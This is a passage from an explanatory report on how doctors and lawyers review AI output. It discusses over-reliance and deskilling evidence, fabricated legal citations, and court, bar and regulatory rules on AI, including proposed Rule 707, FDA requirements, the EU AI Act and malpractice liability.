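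In the experiment with the effective drug, physicians who liked AI, or who thought this system was reliable, were no more influenced by the labels than other physicians. A hospital therefore can't assume that sceptical doctors will make better reviewers.

The participants were recruited online, said they were doctors, and worked on an artificial task without patient histories. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed that it had. If so, some deference to it would be reasonable after they had seen only a few dozen outcomes. The same team had found this pattern among members of the public in an earlier study that did not present the labels as coming from an AI, so the participants may have been trusting labels in general. The finding would then be less specific to AI, but wrong labels from an AI would do just as much harm.

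### A certified system that saved time

The randomised trial ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that received European certification for medical use in March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three cases of rare disease, using either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
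|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis was right | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis was among their top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The physicians with Prof. Valmed worked more than twice as fast, which is a benefit if their diagnoses are just as good. But their review did not measurably improve on the software's leading diagnosis. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance.

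Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group also became more overconfident. After they used the system, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. About two thirds called the system trustworthy, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it.

Three difficult cases are too few to show how the system performs in ordinary practice, and only about a quarter of the physicians specialised in rheumatology. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, had a better result. Students using a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. Those using the model averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. The extra time may have helped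 them to question the model's suggestions, but the trials had different participants, so comparing them can't show that it did.

### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A doctor who lets an AI system do most of the work may gradually lose the skills she needs to correct it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Scientific American reports that the doctors had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies and could use the AI on some days but not others.

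*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* examined only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. At those rates, they would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000. A higher detection rate reduces the risk of later bowel cancer and death, according to the paper.

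*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. It notes that the Polish study was not randomised and that the season or the mix of patients may explain the drop. For example, if the clinics scheduled higher-risk patients for days when the tool was available, detection without it would have fallen even if no doctor had lost skill. The doctors may also have become less attentive when nothing on the screen prompted them, which would be just as bad for patients but perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

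Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent because a prospective trial found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but nobody yet knows how common or lasting it is.

Even a moderate loss could make review useless. Suppose the radiologist from the first example used to fix 50% of the system's mistakes, for a final accuracy of 90.5%. If she now fixes only 30%, accuracy falls to 88.5%, and her review slightly lowers accuracy instead of slightly raising it. A hospital could easily miss a change of two percentage points.

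### Errors that a reviewer cannot see

Lawyers reviewing a document also have difficulty catching what it leaves out. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, a misquotation or a false account of what a court decided, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a binding decision or an important fact. A lawyer can check for errors of commission against the original sources. Nothing in the document points to an omission, and Williams says that the only way to find one is to redo the work.

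Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool to draft a defence for someone sued over an old debt. The draft disputes the amount and accurately cites six real cases, but it doesn't say that the time limit for suing has passed. If the court applies the limit only when the debtor raises it, the client could lose a case that was easy to win. The lawyer could check every sentence of the draft without finding anything wrong.

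Reviewing a document can reveal some omissions, so Williams goes slightly too far in concluding that it can't, even in principle. A specialist in debt claims would notice at once if a defence didn't deal with the time limit, but only because she already knows that every defence should. She would be much less likely to notice that it left out an unusual fact buried in a long client file.

If an AI system flags healthy tissue, the radiologist can examine the marked spot, but if it misses a tumour, she has to read the whole scan to find it. Even a careful radiologist will catch none of the missed tumours if she looks only at flagged areas.

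Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains which checks catch which legal mistakes. A lawyer can look up and read each case, and use a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, to see whether it is still good law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a harmful concession or a missing argument. These errors matter more as models get better at avoiding cruder ones. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

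Requiring lawyers to check their work does not guarantee that they will. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. A more detailed policy might help lawyers catch subtle errors, but any serious attempt to look up the citations would have exposed the invented ones.

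Williams also notes that existing studies measure how often legal AI tools make mistakes but not how likely anyone is to catch them. A firm could estimate how often its own lawyers catch errors by planting some in draft documents. It would need to delete some important arguments as well as insert false citations, because false citations alone wouldn't test whether lawyers notice omissions.

### What the count of fabricated citations measures

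The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone submitted material that AI had invented, usually false citations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 such cases by November 23, 2026. Eleven months earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the total at about 712.

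The total is still growing, but new cases seem to be appearing more slowly. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better AI models and tools. But he keeps finding older cases, so the counts for the latest quarters may rise, making the decline smaller. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, while the total rose by about 1,620, so roughly 230 of the additions were probably cases from earlier years.

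We can't calculate an error rate from these figures because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 filings with invented material would be 2.3% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings, or 0.02% of 10 million. The total has probably grown quickly. Williams cites a study of 1,600 American federal complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% of the text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026.

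The number of bad filings is also unknown. A case enters the database only if a court notices the problem and mentions it in a decision that Charlotin can find. He finds more cases in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. He says in a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". That may be right given the number of lawsuits, but the database's count can't establish it.

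The database is an especially poor guide to how well lawyers review AI output. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though Hicks reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. In those cases, the lawyer's review failed or never took place. The database doesn't include successful reviews, because courts don't hear about invented cases that lawyers delete before filing. It also lacks most cases in which an AI tool left out a good argument, because judges seldom learn of the omission.

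A British collection has similar limits. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists 64% of its 100 entries under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers. The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that they do not show which group makes more mistakes.

### Forming one's own view first

A common suggestion is for professionals to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. In the dermatology study, judging first made physicians who received written rationales defer less to the AI, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

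Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with physicians who gave theirs first. The trial involved 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In both groups, the system then summarised where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each possible diagnosis.

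| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their own view first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's view first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Deferring to the AI was usually a good idea in this trial because it was better than the physicians. Having physicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's may protect patients more when the system is weak, just as independent thinking helped the experienced recruiters who had the less accurate system.

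Physicians who judged first scored 75% before they consulted the AI, and part of their later gain may have come from looking at the case twice. In the ALLIANCE trial, physicians who never used the AI also improved, from 23.3% on their first answers to 35.0% on their final ones, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026). But a second look cannot explain the 85% scored by physicians who saw the AI's view first, because they answered only once.

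The AI's advice sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among physicians who judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The physicians also influenced the AI. When it had seen a physician's three possible diagnoses, its own list included all of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her own view and not show it to the AI until the AI has answered.

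Even if recording both views doesn't improve accuracy straight away, it lets the hospital calculate how often its doctors spoil the AI's right answers and how often they fix its wrong ones, once the correct diagnoses are known. The hospital can then ask them to review the cases where they are likely to help. Take the system that was 98% accurate for patients with unscarred lungs and 68% accurate for those with scarred lungs, and suppose that a radiologist spoils 5% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones in both groups.

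| Scans she reviews | Correct readings out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 9,500 |
| All | 9,175 |
| Only those of scarred lungs | 9,562 |

The hospital would still need to check a random sample of the other scans, or it might not notice if the system became less accurate.

In law, forming one's own view first can reveal omissions. Before reading the AI's draft defence in the debt case, the lawyer could spend ten minutes listing the points it should cover. If the time limit is on her list but not in the draft, she will notice the omission. The list won't help with points she would never have thought of. To find those, she would have to do the research herself, which could take as long as working without AI.

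Williams suggests a compromise in which the lawyer uses AI only for the parts of her work where she can check the output and has evidence of how well the tool performs. For example, she might let it summarise letters that she can quickly read herself, but decide on her own which defences to raise.

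## What courts, professional bodies and liability law require

Williams's compromise is close to what American legal ethics already expects of lawyers. But the rules in law and medicine differ on what justifies relying on AI. Some accept test results, others call for an explanation, and a few require nothing of the system as long as a professional has checked its output.

### Rules for lawyers

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in 2024. It interprets model rules of conduct that bind lawyers only where a state has adopted them, but Williams treats the opinion as the national baseline. A lawyer must reasonably understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may draw on other people's expertise to do so. She must also verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. She may check less if her experience with the tool gives her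 a reasonable basis for relying on it. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts. If she tests a tool on some of them and finds the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the rest.

This is the Validation View on a small scale, because the justification for relying on the tool is a test on the same kind of work. Much depends on how many contracts she tests it on. A tool that gets one summary in ten wrong would still produce 10 correct summaries in a row about 35% of the time, but 30 in a row only about 4%.

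New York's rule on AI in court papers, Part 161, took effect on June 1, 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) allows lawyers and people representing themselves to use AI, and says they should not have to disclose it when they file, because their duties are the same either way. An appendix contains a model rule, which individual judges may adopt, that requires anyone who prepares a paper with AI to review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they have done so, and the judge may punish them if they have not.

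The order requires this review only where a judge has adopted the model rule, although a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026) describes Part 161 as requiring it of every lawyer who uses AI. Where the judge has not adopted the model rule, lawyers still have to follow an older rule, under which signing a paper certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument.

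Unlike Opinion 512, the model rule does not reduce the checking required when a tool has tested well. A lawyer whose tool had cited 10,000 cases without inventing one would still have to make sure that the next case exists. She would rely on a legal database for this instead of the AI, which is sensible because looking up a case takes seconds. But the certificate covers only invented material. If the filing leaves out a binding decision or misdescribes a real one, the court has to rely on her general professional duties.

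The High Court in England took a similar approach in *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025. In one of the two cases it heard together, a solicitor had submitted documents citing 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. His client had found the cases with AI, and the solicitor had not checked them. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers complied.

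New York's court system has an interim policy for its judges and staff that treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research, because they may invent citations. An advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgement, which fits their duty to state reasons. In a survey that Williams cites, more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research.

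### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams argues that lawyers cannot properly carry out these duties. To decide how to check a tool's work on a task, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious its failures are and how easy they are to spot. For most legal work, nobody has measured this. Official training materials in New York still tell lawyers to find out whether a tool has "a known error rate", and the state bar association tells them to vet tools for reliability while acknowledging that independent benchmarks are not available.

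Institutions rely on training, checklists, written policies and mandatory review. These can show that a lawyer followed a procedure, but not that the procedure catches errors. Official approval can also mislead. When the court system's technology division approves an AI tool for judges and staff, this means only that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is good at any particular legal task.

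Williams also objects that the testing falls to the people least able to do it. Under the guidance, legal aid organisations should measure their own error rates, though few have the staff or expertise. People who represent themselves have the same duties as lawyers when they sign a court filing, and an AI model may be the only help they have. Judges have also had to improvise tests. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York case about a trust, an expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages. The court put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The test showed that Copilot's answers varied, but it didn't measure how often Copilot gets such calculations wrong.

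The strongest argument for a duty to check is that a court dealing with one lawyer can enforce little else. It cannot fairly punish her for ignoring an error rate that nobody has measured, but an invented citation is strong evidence that she did not look it up. According to Mondaq's *The more things change the more they stay the same*, the New York judge in *Ader* said that the "use of AI is not the problem per se". The problem was lawyers who "abdicate their responsibility" for the accuracy of what they tell the court. Lawyers can know in advance what this duty requires, and it does not go out of date when a developer releases a new model.

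Even this duty can be hard to enforce. A New York judge writes in the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* that questions remain about how courts will enforce existing ethical duties. Williams cites the same judge's conclusion that courts can now obtain only evidence of process, such as draft histories and logs of what a lawyer typed into the tool.

The reply is convincing for invented citations, because a lawyer who looks up all 20 cases in a brief does not need to know how often her tool invents them. It is weaker for a missing defence or a subtle misreading, because "carefully review" tells her little about where to look, and the court may never learn that she missed the problem. The reply also justifies only what courts do when they discipline individuals. Bar associations and court administrators could commission shared tests and publish the results. Williams's criticism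 applies mainly to these bodies, which can act on it without dropping the duty to check.

### AI output as evidence in court

Part 161 does not cover evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness who relies on AI to show that her methods are reliable, but there is a gap when the witness is not an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant committed the crime, which no rule squarely prevents.

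Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The latest version, in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and a person giving the same opinion would have to be an expert. The party would have to notify the other side and show that the output will help the judge or jury, is based on enough data, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

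Suppose a creditor wants to prove that a debtor signed a letter acknowledging the debt. A paralegal runs the signature through an AI handwriting tool and reports a match. Under the committee's draft note, the judge would consider whether the tool's training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone had validated it in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators had tested it. The judge would also consider whether someone could reproduce the result, and whether the debtor's side knew enough about how the tool works. Durán would recognise most of these as reliability indicators.

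The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. If nobody can explain the process, the note says the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft therefore starts from something like the Explanation View and allows validation as an exception, whereas London would start from validation. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reported that Judge Sullivan, a committee member, said early on that a machine might be reliable even if no witness could explain how it learns.

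A court has some reason to be stricter than a hospital, because the debtor's lawyer can cross-examine a handwriting expert but not a program, and jurors may assume that a machine is right. But an expert could meet much of the requirement by describing how developers built and tested the tool, even without saying which pen strokes produced this match. Theunissen and Browning would call that an institutional explanation.

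Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published its first version for comment in August 2025. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine generated evidence challenges the federal rules*. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

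For now, a federal judge who doubts the paralegal's evidence has to use more general powers, such as excluding evidence when the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other places are drafting their own rules. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the Canadian province expected to have the text of its rules in November.

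### What device regulators ask for

The written rules of medical device regulators come closest to London's view. A developer must state what a device is for and give evidence that it is suitable for that use, although in the United States the evidence often shows only that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. For software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, the FDA's regulations require the developer to show that it improves the performance of people reading scans of the intended patients. The labelling must describe those patients, the intended users, the test results and the situations in which the software may fail.

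The developer of a system that marks possible lung tumours therefore has to test radiologists and software together, much as Schmidt and Blatt recommend. But it can use stored scans, so the test need not show whether patients live longer. The stated use also limits how the developer may market the system, but doctors may still use it in other ways. If the system is labelled for adults, a radiologist who uses it on a child does not normally break any FDA rule, though the child's family might cite the label against her in court.

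American law also now partly addresses the update problem. Since 2022, a statute has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. The developer sets out what it intends to change and how it will test each new version, and can then make those changes without a new application. This avoids a new trial for every update, but makes patients depend on the quality of the developer's own tests.

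Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, but a program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's records might qualify if it shows the guideline it followed. In effect, Congress let an explanation replace the regulator's tests. That is reasonable if doctors check the guideline, but in experiments people have often accepted wrong answers that came with plausible reasons.

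The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Their developers must tell users how accurate a system is, what may make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must also design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the risk of relying on it too much. These obligations are taking effect in stages.

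### A right to an explanation

European law also gives some patients a right to an explanation, but specifies very little about what it must contain. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines an AI system that gives a spot on a patient's lung an 87% chance of being cancer. When the patient asks why the system gave that estimate, the radiologist has a confidence score and a heat map, but neither explains it.

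The AI Act probably gives such patients a more limited legal basis for seeking an explanation than Ankolekar suggests. Its right to "clear and meaningful explanations" covers decisions based on AI systems with listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. A system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. Where the right applies, patients can ask about the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This is close to Buijsman's proposal that institutions should explain the decision rather than the model.

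The other possible source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions "based solely on automated processing". Most medical decisions fall outside this description because a doctor formally makes them. Ankolekar points out that human oversight, though meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. Patients could lose the explanation even if their doctor approves every output without thinking, which does nothing to protect them.

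The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole in cases about credit. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. By analogy, a patient could argue that a hospital whose doctors almost always follow an AI system is making automated decisions. In 2025 the court added that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, and that it may be enough to tell people how the result would have changed if their data had been different. For a lung scan, the explanation might be that the system would not have flagged a smaller spot with smoother edges. Nobody yet knows how far courts will apply these rulings to medicine.

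Patients may not understand even a correct explanation. According to Ankolekar, between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what the alternatives are. Hospitals could then test patients' understanding by asking them about these points after an appointment. A radiologist could provide this information from a good validation study and her own medical knowledge, without knowing how the system reached its output. If the law came to accept this information as a meaningful explanation, an opaque system could meet the legal standard.

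### Doctors who disagree with AI

A patient who sues for negligence must normally show that the doctor fell below the standard of reasonable care. Courts have few precedents on how an AI system's advice affects that standard, so researchers have turned to simulated trials. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, with serious consequences for the patient. The researchers compared cases in which an AI system had flagged the problem with cases in which it had agreed with the radiologist.

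| What the radiologist missed | Harm to the patient | Jurors who sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | Irreversible brain damage | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | Death | 78.7% |

In both scenarios, jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to find against a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

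Some difference is reasonable, because the flag was a warning that the radiologist could have acted on. How much blame she deserves for dismissing it depends on how often such warnings are false. In the earlier example, where the system had 95% sensitivity and specificity and 1% of patients had the disease, only 16% of flags were right. A careful radiologist would have to dismiss many of that system's flags, and would sometimes be wrong. Jurors who hear only that the system is "95% accurate" could easily think most of its flags are right, so her lawyer should tell them the actual share.

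In both scenarios, the AI was also right and the radiologist wrong. Real lawsuits tend to follow the same pattern, because a patient has little reason to sue when a doctor correctly dismisses a false alarm. A jury that sees only a missed cancer may not realise how many needless scans the same doctor spared other patients. Mock jurors' verdicts have no consequences for a real doctor, though, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often doctors would lose.

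The likely effect is defensive medicine, meaning tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Suppose a radiologist rechecks 1,000 flags and judges them all to be false alarms, but 3% are cancers. As before, a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a needless second scan.

| | Needless scans | Missed cancers | Harm to patients | Possible lawsuits over missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
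| Rescan all 1,000 patients | 970 | 0 | 970 | 0 |
| Rescan none | 0 | 30 | 270 | 30 |

On these assumptions, the patients as a group are better off without the scans, but the radiologist is safer from lawsuits if she orders them all. A flag can therefore change what she does even if she does not believe it. If missing a cancer were 50 times as bad as a needless scan, rescanning everyone would be right for the patients too, so fear of lawsuits does not always lead to the wrong decision.

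Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held doctors more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopted the technology, or regulators. Yet doctors usually know less about a system's weaknesses than the company that built it, and did not choose it for the hospital. Bernstein and colleagues found that doctors could reduce their risk of liability by double-checking AI results, if they have time.

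In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A complete shield could leave doctors with too little reason to check a system's output. Disclosure would not weaken that incentive, and it would help a radiologist who had good reason to dismiss an AI system's flag, since she can tell a jury how often the system is wrong only if someone has measured it.
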